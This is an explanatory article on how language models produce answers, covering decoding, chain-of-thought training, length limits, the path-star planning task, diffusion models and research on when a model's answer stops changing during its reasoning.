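# Time pressure, early commitment and multiple candidate answers in AI reasoning

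## How language models produce an answer, and where time pressure enters

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these programs. The model writes one piece, adds it to the text and computes again, so a long answer takes many rounds. Researchers disagree about whether this process limits a model's reasoning. A person with a hard problem can keep two or three possible answers in mind and put off choosing between them, but it is not obvious that a program that has to write something at every step can do the same. Producing each piece also takes time and money, so users and the companies that serve them often want answers sooner.

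### From a prompt to a token

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of one. A model's vocabulary holds between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand of them. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, illustrates the prediction with the code fragment "const x = await", after which a well-trained model gives a high probability to "fetch" and almost none to "banana".

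Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out the arithmetic. The network passes the text through a stack of layers, and at each token and layer it computes a list of numbers, the hidden state. The list at the last token and the last layer, usually a few thousand numbers long, works as a summary of everything so far. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token a score, z. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

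$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Choosing a token from these probabilities is a separate step, and there is more than one way to do it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the leading token in the example would come up two times in three, and the same prompt can lead to different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax. The lower the temperature, the more likely the leading token is to be drawn; at a temperature of 0.5, its share rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Chat systems commonly also discard the least probable tokens before drawing. If the implausible tokens together held 3 per cent of the probability at each step and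 were left in, a text of 500 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one of them, as Aboulalaâ calculates, and everything after it would build on the mistake.

### The most probable token and the most probable answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt x and all the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

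Greedy decoding makes each factor as large as it can when its turn comes. This does not make the product as large as possible. Suppose a user asks which American city a certain writer comes from, and the model's probabilities (invented here) look like this:

| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| New (0.60) | York (0.40) | 0.24 |
| New (0.60) | Orleans (0.35) | 0.21 |
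| New (0.60) | Haven (0.25) | 0.15 |
| Los (0.40) | Angeles (0.95) | 0.38 |
| Los (0.40) | Alamos (0.05) | 0.02 |

Greedy decoding writes "New", because 0.60 is higher than 0.40, and then "York". The result has a probability of 0.24, while "Los Angeles" has 0.38. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) also warns, with its own example, that greedy choices are not guaranteed to produce the most likely sequence.

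The short-sightedness in this example comes from the greedy rule, not from writing one token at a time. Sampling also writes one token at a time, but it produces "Los Angeles" in 38 per cent of runs, which matches the probability of that whole answer. Beam search keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step and extends all of them. If it kept two, it would extend both "New" and "Los" and end at "Los Angeles". On open-ended writing, however, beam search tends to produce short, repetitive text, and Aboulalaâ notes that conversational systems have largely abandoned it. The most probable answer may also be false. The writer may come from New Haven, because a high probability means only that a text is typical of what the model has learned.

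Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that the product formula can express any pattern of probabilities over whole texts, however much planning went into those texts. A good enough next-token predictor could therefore reproduce any such pattern in principle, though training may not produce one that good.

### Why the pick stays, and how later text can correct it

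The model adds each token it picks to the text, and every later pass through the network takes that token as input. A 200-token reply takes 200 passes, and no pass can delete what an earlier one produced.

A model may correct its answer in the text that follows. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives an example in which Gemma 4, an ordinary left-to-right model, was asked to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the instruction "Give the answer first then provide the reasoning, be concise." Gemma 4 wrote "−1". It then worked through the calculation correctly, arrived at −25, and appended a correction, leaving the wrong answer at the top of the reply.

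The same report describes a different kind of model, DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining Gemma 4. It starts from a block of 256 random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. On the same sum it also began by favouring −1, moved to −15 on the next step, and settled on −25 within five steps. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that in a left-to-right model each token depends on the earlier ones but cannot influence them, whereas a diffusion model can revise any token in the block based on all the others. DiffusionGemma still commits eventually, because it fixes each finished block before starting the next.

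One sum is weak evidence, and the prompt asked for the answer at the point where it was hardest to get right. DiffusionGemma is also the weaker model overall, which its makers attribute partly to a short retraining and to choices that favoured speed. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental comparison, says that writing left to right makes earlier choices hard to revisit, but that models that write this way have still reached state-of-the-art results.

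### Reasoning before the answer

The obvious remedy for Gemma 4's problem is to have the model write out its reasoning before its final answer. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. Google researchers formally described the technique in 2022, according to Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*, and the simplest version only requires telling the model to go step by step.

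Writing down intermediate results helps because a single pass runs through a fixed number of layers. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let Me Think!* that this number limits how many steps the network can perform one after another. A calculation that needs more steps than that can be spread over several passes, with each pass starting from the results already written down. In the sum above, a model that has written "56 − 81" has only a subtraction left to do.

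Prompting came first, but developers now train models to reason at length. The best-documented early case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model first goes through next-token training, in which it learns to predict each token of a text from the correct tokens before it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes rewarded attempts more probable. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right markers, but no weight to the reasoning itself.

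DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 attempts at each question during training. The training rule scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the markers, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

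Accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. The model's reasoning also grew longer and began returning to earlier steps, often with the word "wait", although DeepSeek did not explicitly reward either change. Each attempt was at first limited to 32,768 tokens. When DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200, accuracy and length both jumped, which suggests that the old limit had constrained the model, much as time pressure would.

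If training rewards only the outcome, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, observe that outcome rewards improve answers but don't depend on how the model reached them. Developers could reward each step instead, but that normally requires people to label the steps, and such labels are expensive and scarce.

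### What "time pressure" can mean

People who say that language models reason under time pressure may mean any of three things, which call for different remedies.

One source of pressure is the order of writing. The model has to write each token before it computes the next, just as Gemma 4 had to write a number. This pressure doesn't come from a time limit. A model may write 30,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, and with a larger allowance it would still have to write each token before computing the next.

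Training can also reward brevity. Under a length penalty, the reward falls as the reasoning gets longer, so the model learns to finish early even when the user is in no hurry. Brevity can also be a side effect of training. Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma for speed, and according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the final version is so concise that it misses the gains that longer reasoning usually brings. Companies have a commercial motive to shorten reasoning because long reasoning can be slow and expensive. Scientific American describes one method that increased a model's response time from about five seconds to five minutes, and quotes estimates of between $17 and more than $1,000 for a single task with OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model.

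People can also set limits and deadlines when they use a model. Some limits simply cut the reply off. OpenAI's guide for developers explains that a reply stops when it reaches its maximum length, sometimes before the model has produced any visible text, and recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. Other limits work by telling the model about them. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a running countdown of the tokens left for a job, inserted into the text the model reads. The countdown is advisory and the model may overrun it, but it still changes the model's behaviour. If the budget is far too small for the work, Claude may cut the task down, stop early with a partial result, or decline to start.

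However, telling a model about a limit does not always make it work within that limit. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, struggled to keep to token budgets written into its prompt.

The "effort" settings on current commercial models combine training with a limit. The user picks a level, and the model has been trained how to behave at each one. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting a behavioural signal and says that lower levels trade some capability for faster, cheaper responses. On long agent prompts, where a model uses tools to carry out a job, the company's small Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip a search, stop early or leave out a check.

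Strictly speaking, only rewards for brevity and limits on length are time pressure, because they favour finishing sooner. Writing from left to right does not, so we can infer little about its effects from evidence about time pressure, or the reverse. If a tight token limit lowers accuracy, for example, left-to-right writing may have played no part. Longer reasoning is not always better, either. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 had a best range of reasoning length for each problem, and that accuracy fell beyond it.

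### Where a model could keep several answers open

Next-token probabilities are the most visible place where a model has several candidates at once. In the city example, "New" and "Los" are both possible until the model draws one. But these are candidates for a single token, not for a whole answer. Two quite different answers may begin with the same word, and the same answer may be worded in ways that begin differently. After the draw, only the chosen token is added to the text.

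The model computes its next-word probabilities from a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. This list has room for much more than the next word, and it might encode several whole answers at once, which researchers call superposition. Writing a token does not erase this information, because later passes can still use what the network computed at earlier positions. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that researchers could read a model's eventual answer from the hidden state before the answer appeared in the text, even when it was wrong. This is evidence of a leaning towards one answer, but not that the hidden state encodes several at once.

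A model can keep several candidate answers in its written reasoning. It can work through one approach, write "alternatively", try another and compare the two. OpenAI's guide describes reasoning tokens as serving partly to consider multiple approaches. These candidates stay in the text, and a person can read them if the developer shows the reasoning. But they use up tokens, and the model has to work through them one at a time. It may also use the space poorly. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 tended to go back over versions of a problem it had already examined, which they call rumination.

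Finally, a user can run the model several times on the same prompt and treat each sample as a candidate, which is the simplest form of parallel reasoning. The user takes the most common answer (majority voting) or has another program pick the best one (best-of-n). Voting over 16 samples raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 77.9 to 86.7 per cent. Each run can settle on an answer immediately, without considering alternatives, because the variety comes from random sampling.

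Pressure to finish sooner would affect these places differently. Alternatives in the probabilities or the hidden state take up no extra tokens, so a length limit does not directly affect them. A short limit would first cut alternatives in the written reasoning. Separate samples cost money but add hardly any waiting time if they run in parallel.

### The views in dispute

The argument is mostly about early commitment, in which a model's answer becomes fixed well before its reasoning ends. That answer may be right. Premature commitment is the harmful case, in which a wrong answer or flawed reasoning goes uncorrected. Researchers usually test for early commitment by cutting the reasoning off partway and making the model answer immediately.

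*ParaThinker* (2025) argues that because a model writes in sequence, its early tokens commit it to a line of thought, and a bad start is hard to escape. The paper calls this problem "Tunnel Vision". In one experiment, a small model had to continue from the openings of its own failed attempts at AIME problems, and its accuracy fell as those openings got longer.

A rival view is that the text a model writes poorly reflects what it is computing. The hidden state can hold alternatives that the model never writes down, so a model that writes a single line of reasoning may still represent others internally. Supporters of this view have to show that the hidden state does contain these alternatives and that they affect what the model later writes.

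Mirtaheri and colleagues argue that on problems with many steps, each dependent on the one before, one long chain of thought can achieve as much as exponentially many short ones. If so, keeping more candidates open would help little on such problems.

Others attribute the problem to training rather than architecture. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that next-token training can fail to teach a model to look ahead, even on an easy task. Gai and colleagues report that early commitment can emerge during reinforcement learning and that a different reward reduces it. This view is unusually easy to test because, if it is right, changing the training should improve a model that still writes from left to right.

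## Finding a path in a star-shaped graph: what next-token training can fail to teach

The best-known evidence for blaming training comes from a small puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan wanted the simplest task in which a model must work out a later token before it can write an earlier one, and they settled on finding a path through a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with arrows between them. In their "path-star" graphs, several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node and never meet. Here is one with five arms, with invented numbers:

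- 17 → 42 → 8 → 63 → 91
- 17 → 5 → 77 → 30 → 12
- 17 → 58 → 21 → 4 → 66
- 17 → 83 → 39 → 95 → 70
- 17 → 26 → 51 → 14 → 48

The model gets the twenty arrows in random order, not arranged by arm as they are here. It also gets the centre (17) and the end of one arm, say 12, and has to write the path 17, 5, 77, 30, 12.

The easy way to solve this is to work backwards from 12. The only arrow into 12 comes from 30, the arrow into 30 comes from 77, and the arrow into 77 comes from 5, so three look-ups give 5 as the first step. Going forwards is harder because five arrows leave 17, and nothing near the centre shows which one leads to 12.

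### What the model learns instead

In the example, next-token training involves four predictions after the centre, each with the correct earlier tokens in place:

| Path so far | Token to predict | Simplest way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5 | Trace back from 12 through 30 and 77 |
| 17, 5 | 77 | Look up the arrow that leaves 5 |
| 17, 5, 77 | 30 | Look up the arrow that leaves 77 |
| 17, 5, 77, 30 | 12 | Look up the arrow that leaves 30 |

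The last three predictions each take one look-up and don't depend on the target. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Because the shortcut is simple, the model learns it early.

The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is a sum over the tokens of the path:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \log P(r_i \mid \text{graph}, r_0, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

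Here r₀ is the centre and r₁ is the first step. Once the model can copy along an arm, the last three terms are close to zero and only the first still matters. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the five neighbours of 17, that term is log 5, about 1.6. It then predicts 80 per cent of the tokens correctly during training but would find only 20 per cent of the paths.

The model could still learn the first step from that one remaining term. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard, because any wrong look-up in the chain makes the first node wrong, so a nearly correct method does no better than a hopeless one. With ten candidate operations for each of three look-ups, the model would have to search 1,000 combinations, and each extra look-up would multiply that by ten. They concede that the search could be much smaller if a network reused one operation for every step, as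 this task allows.

The results fit the argument. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs until the models fitted the training data, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With five arms, where chance is 20 per cent, a small transformer (the usual design for language models) found 19.1 per cent of the paths, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large found 19.4 per cent, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, found 20.2 per cent. With two arms, where chance is 50 per cent, all three scored just under 50.

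Two further tests support the explanation. When the experimenters supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the target. And when GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with no path to copy, it still scored only 18.9 per cent. So the first step is hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes help that the rest of the path could have given.

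### Why this is different from compounding errors

Yann LeCun and others have made an older criticism of next-token prediction, which concerns text generation rather than training. If a model has a probability ε of making an error at each token and never recovers, its chance of writing L tokens without an error is (1 − ε)^L. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 200 tokens, the chance is about 13 per cent.

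The formula assumes that the model has already learned to predict each next token well, but on the star graph it hasn't. It errs at the first step and rarely after that. Given the correct first node, the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes. A program that checks the text and backs up after a mistake might fix compounding errors, but Bachmann and Nagarajan say that no such addition can rescue a model that never learned the plan.

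This seems too strong for their own graphs. If a model picks one of five arms at random and follows it perfectly, and a program keeps any path that ends at the target, ten independent attempts will find a correct path about 89 per cent of the time. But this is trial and error, and it works because there is only one choice to get right and the result is easy to check. With four such choices in a row, only one attempt in 625 would succeed on average.

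### Reversing the path and predicting several tokens

Bachmann and Nagarajan then trained the same models to write the path from the target back to the centre. Each prediction now required only a single look-up, and accuracy with five arms rose to between 99 and 100 per cent for all three models. The networks could evidently represent and learn the backward method, but ordinary training on the forward path did not lead them to it.

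Their other remedy kept the forward order but replaced the correct path tokens in the model's input with a meaningless placeholder, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large reached 99.0 per cent accuracy with five arms, and it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as it would if it was working backwards. But this "teacherless" training failed completely with twenty arms, Mamba never learned the task this way, and the small transformer learned only the smallest graph.

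### Replies from later work

Arvid Frydenlund has made the most persistent criticism. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure but blamed part of it on the shuffled list of arrows. When the list kept each arm in one piece and the question came first, every training run succeeded with two to five arms. But Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, pointed out that a model could then find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the target, which makes the result weak evidence.

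The second paper has better counterexamples. In one, each arm's arrows stayed in order but were mixed with those of the other arms, and ordinary training could then succeed. In another, Frydenlund hid or replaced some of the correct path tokens during training. If 5 is hidden, the model can't find 77 by looking up the arrow that leaves 5. It has to trace back from 12, which takes two look-ups and is an easier piece of the three-step problem. On this account, the model needs easier pieces like this one, and with them it can learn the task even if the shortcut remains available.

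Frydenlund concludes that the original claim is unfounded or at least extremely limited. The first experiment shows that next-token training can teach the task in a slightly different form. The second is weaker evidence against the claim, because hiding correct tokens changes the feature of training that Bachmann and Nagarajan had criticised. Most of the fixes also worked less well as the graphs grew. The evidence still supports the narrower claim that next-token training can miss an easy method when the data contain a shortcut and no intermediate steps. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for this kind of learning.

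The shortcut explains only part of next-token training's difficulty. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a tree that branches at every step, so the previous node never determines the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction began to learn this task as data and model size increased, but models trained to predict several future tokens still did better in most settings.

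### Multi-token prediction in larger models

In the usual form of multi-token prediction, the model has extra outputs that predict tokens further ahead, while the correct earlier tokens stay in its input. After training, it can still write one token at a time. Huang and colleagues found that predicting one additional token was enough to solve graphs with two arms of five nodes, where next-token training stayed at 50 per cent. Their analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests that this works because the extra target teaches the first layer to find the end node, and the second layer then finds the node before it.

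*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) reports that two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2, used multi-token prediction. That does not mean they overcame the star-graph problem. When Zuhri and colleagues trained small models with DeepSeek's variant, accuracy stayed at about 19 per cent on graphs with five arms of length five, which is near chance. Accuracy was also near chance on graphs with three arms of that length, where the original four-token version scored 100 per cent. DeepSeek's variant gives the extra outputs the correct tokens between the current position and the one being predicted, which may allow the model to use the copying shortcut again.

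Zuhri and colleagues had more success with an easier target, training models to rank upcoming tokens by how soon each would appear rather than to predict their exact positions. Their models solved every graph in the test. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also reports accuracy close to 100 per cent for a model trained to predict its own next hidden state.

On ordinary language tasks, the gains from multi-token prediction are mixed. In Zuhri and colleagues' comparison of models with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the original version scored below next-token training on seven of nine standard benchmarks. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis, 2025) reports that earlier versions helped mainly in pretraining and had limited success when developers fine-tuned an existing model. Apart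 from any effect on planning, companies have reason to use the method because it can speed up writing, with the extra outputs drafting several tokens for the model to check at once.

### What the task implies for models that reason first

The star-graph models had to give the first step of the path immediately. A reasoning model can apply the reversal remedy in its chain of thought by writing the path backward, as "12, 30, 77, 5", before giving it in the forward direction.

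Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how much difference this makes. They trained models to give only the first node, without writing any reasoning, and varied the length of the arms. A tiny transformer learned the task when each arm had three nodes beyond the centre, but not four. (Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest arms had four, which may explain why they saw complete failure.) Fine-tuned versions of the far larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached only five. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off and a few worked examples in the prompt, reached seven. Yet when training included the backward trace as written text, models solved arms of twenty steps after only 20 training updates.

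Again, the hard part was mostly discovering the method. Models trained on five-step graphs could handle up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to handle at least 15 steps without writing out any of them, because their training mixed short problems with long ones.

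Reinforcement learning also changes the training signal, because the model continues from its own tokens instead of the correct ones. A model that guesses among five arms would be right in about three of 16 attempts, so a scoring rule like DeepSeek's would reward some attempts. This might reinforce backward tracing if some attempts happened to contain it, or it might only reinforce lucky guesses. None of these star-graph studies trained models this way, so the question is open.

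The task is therefore weak evidence about whether a reasoning model will fail at planning. It is better evidence about what a model can work out before it writes anything, but even that evidence needs careful interpretation. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models and do not know whether the failure extends to everyday text, and experiments with rhyming verse suggest that large models do plan some words ahead. Because the star-graph model has no information that favours any of its five candidates, its failure is not a case of choosing too soon, and delaying the choice without further reasoning would not help.

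### Diffusion models can settle early too

If writing from left to right caused early commitment, models that write in another order might avoid it. Masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill in a few at each step, anywhere in the reply. Unlike DiffusionGemma, they normally cannot change a token once they have filled it in. *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (2025) reports that they often arrive at the right answer early, with up to 99 per cent of answers on some tasks already correct halfway through.

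But *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found that an early answer can also do harm. It tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, on competition mathematics problems with room for 512 tokens. In 74 per cent of replies, the model fixed its answer before most of the reasoning that appears above it. Forcing it to fill blanks roughly from left to right raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points. With 1,024 tokens, the gain almost disappeared, because the model then wrote much less after fixing its answer. On school arithmetic, telling the model to think step by step made answer-first replies more common, and accuracy fell slightly.

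To test whether fixing the answer early caused mistakes, Yeom and colleagues gave the models 640 multiple-choice questions and prevented them from filling in the answer blank until about halfway through generation. LLaDA's accuracy rose from 86.7 to 90.0 per cent. It reached only 87.5 per cent when they instead delayed a reasoning token that the model would have fixed at about the same time as the answer. For Dream-7B, another diffusion model, delaying the answer raised accuracy from 55.3 to 69.7 per cent. Dream had mostly fixed its answers after its reasoning on the competition problems, but it filled a reserved answer blank almost immediately, so when a model fixes its answer depends on the format of the reply as well as the model.

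Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *HiLo-RD*, connect early answers to length limits. They picked 155 problems that LLaDA got wrong with a 512-token limit and right with a 1,024-token limit. Delaying the end of the reply, while keeping the 512-token limit, recovered 43.2 per cent of them, against 30.3 per cent for a comparable change to the generation order that did not target the end. These were selected failures, so the figures don't measure the overall benefit, but they show that the model could solve many of these problems within 512 tokens. They then trained the model to reproduce, under the shorter limit, the hidden states it computed under the longer one. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 68.8 to 78.2 per cent, and its replies became about a quarter shorter.

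## Interrupting the reasoning: when a model's answer stops changing

When a diffusion model fixes its answer early, researchers can see it happen, because the answer appears while the space above it is still blank. A left-to-right model usually writes its answer last, so researchers have to interrupt it to find out when its answer stopped changing. They usually do this with a forced-answer probe, which *Reasoning Theater* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Lanham and colleagues.

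The experimenters first let the model finish its reasoning and answer. They then cut the reasoning off before the first sentence and after each sentence. At each cut, they insert the marker that ends the reasoning and the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is", which the model has to complete. Seven sentences of reasoning therefore give eight forced answers. Suppose the answers to a multiple-choice question are C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The answer changes to D after the fourth sentence and stays there for the remaining three. Over many questions, the share of forced answers that match the final one at each point forms a confidence trajectory.

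### How much text follows the last change

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, ran this probe on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Averaged over four kinds of task, the forced answer changed in only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote about 760 more tokens. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

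| Task | Queries whose answer never changed | Average tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 98.8% | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67.0% | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63.0% | 107 |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | 23.5% | 1,193 |

On mathematics, reasoning changed the answer about three times in four. A different mix of tasks would have given a very different overall result. The table also leaves out brief changes, like the B in the example, because a new answer counted only if it lasted for several sentences. Without that rule, the average over the four tasks falls from about 760 tokens to about 550.

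An answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accuracy was 5.2 per cent, yet in 39 per cent of cases the forced answer never changed.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, asked whether the answer settles gradually or suddenly. At each sentence i they recorded the model's confidence in its forced answer, p, and the change from the sentence before:

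$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}$$

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. If the confidence runs 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.93, 0.95, the boundary is the third sentence, where it jumps by 0.58.

Every piece of reasoning has a largest rise in confidence, so commitment is sudden only if that rise is much larger than the others. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. But the sample favoured big jumps, because Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which the model was wrong without reasoning and the reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5.

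The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Google's gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The reasoning after the boundary often contained hedging and rechecking, but the model's confidence in its answer stayed high.

To test whether that later text affected the answer, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs, compared with 95 per cent when they altered a fifth of those after it. The comparison was uneven because the first test also removed everything after the boundary, leaving the model no later reasoning in which to correct the errors, while the second left the earlier reasoning intact. Altering half of the later numbers changed 28 per cent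 of the answers, so the later text did have some effect.

### Stopping at the boundary

If the later tokens rarely change the answer, a company could save money by not generating them. Running a forced-answer probe after every sentence would cost too much, so both groups trained a small classifier to detect from the model's hidden states when the answer had settled.

Scalena and colleagues report cutting up to 55 per cent of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy, but results varied widely. On MATH-500, a cautious setting cut 26 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's tokens and kept 98 per cent of its accuracy, while a bolder one cut 39 per cent and kept 89 per cent. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the model's accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent when only 6 per cent of its tokens were cut.

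Datta and colleagues could cut about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B while losing around two percentage points of accuracy or less. Beyond that, accuracy fell steeply. On mathematics, a classifier trained on all four tasks lost 1.3 points when it saved 502 tokens, but 19 points when it saved 1,048. A modest cut removes mostly redundant text, but cutting further starts to remove reasoning that the model needed.

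### Does a forced answer reveal a decision?

The probe pushes the model to answer, perhaps before it has an answer. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared these forced answers with what happened when they cut the reasoning at the same points but let the model continue freely, eight times from each cut. They counted the answer as recoverable once at least six of the eight continuations reached the correct one, or at least seven for models running without a thinking mode. By this measure, 52 to 88 per cent of the tokens came after the answer was recoverable, with the highest figures on programming tasks.

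The two tests gave very different results. After a tenth of GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning on MATH-500, the answer was recoverable on 92 per cent of problems, but the forced answer was right on only 22 per cent. In one case, Qwen3-32B had to calculate 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to − 100, which equals −50. All eight free continuations reached −50, but the forced answer stayed at 50 until at least 80 per cent of the way through the reasoning. In another, the model had to apply f(x) = 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root. The correct answer is 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two applications. The model had apparently given an intermediate result as its final answer.

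Wang and Zhu conclude that models "know" an answer before they can say it. This goes further than their evidence, because the model can do the remaining reasoning during a free continuation. In a check on 50 problems, the continuations agreed about 90 per cent of the time after only 2 per cent of the reasoning. On MATH-500, fresh attempts without the opening reasoning did nearly as well as continuations from the 10 per cent point. So "recoverable" may often mean only that the model can solve the problem. The opening seems to matter more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, where voting over fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than voting over continuations.

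The range of 52 to 88 per cent is therefore poor evidence of early decisions. The gap between the two tests is better evidence that early forced answers are unreliable. Stopping at the first forced answer would have lowered accuracy by 41 to 62 points. Wang and Zhu's method instead stops once free continuations agree. This avoids that loss and shortens the wait, but uses three to five times as many tokens in total.

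Agreement between successive forced answers is no safer as a signal to stop. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 684 pieces of reasoning from two models. In half of them, forced answers first agreed within the first tenth of the text. The answer at that first agreement was right 27.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85.2 per cent when the model finished. The study also tried two wordings of the probe on the same text. They were almost equally accurate overall, but early in the reasoning they could produce different wrong answers. This suggests that the model had not yet settled on an answer in those cases, since both wordings should otherwise have produced the same one.

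*When Does a Language Model Commit?*, which supplied the earlier evidence that hidden states carry a leaning, avoids the interruption altogether. At each token, the paper computes how probable the model finds each of a fixed list of answers as a continuation of the text so far. With two possible answers, the measure is

$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88 per cent of the two answers' combined probability. Commitment occurs at the first token where the eventual answer leads by at least 2 and never loses the lead afterwards.

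The experimenters asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and told it to give its verdict at the end of a short, fixed format. The verdict came after about 43 tokens on average, and the model committed to it about 17 tokens earlier. When the model had to say whether one sum was larger than another, it committed about 31 tokens before its verdict and was less accurate. In eight of those comparisons, it committed to a wrong answer.

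This definition of "commitment" is exact but narrow. The result depends on which wordings of "yes" and "no" the experimenter supplies, and the lead may not last until the end of the reply. When the experimenters altered the hidden state to shift δ, the shifts were small and the written answer did not reliably change. They describe δ as a forecast of the answer and do not treat it as a belief.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a classifier reading hidden states just before the model mentions a candidate answer may be detecting the coming mention rather than a decision to give that answer. The model might be about to write "it could be 12" and then reject 12.

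A forced answer is thus a good guide to what a user would get by stopping the model at that moment, which is what a company saving tokens needs to know, but a weaker guide to what the model would have answered if it had continued. The difference shrinks as the reasoning proceeds. In Wang and Zhu's data, the gap between free and forced answers fell from 54 points when 10 per cent of the reasoning was done to less than 5 by 70 per cent.

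### Accuracy keeps rising

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, made five open models answer after each tenth of their reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the models scored 31 to 42 per cent with no reasoning and 49 to 73 per cent with all of it. The rise was similar on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose fastest after the 60 per cent mark, which seems hard to reconcile with the models settling on an answer at the midpoint.

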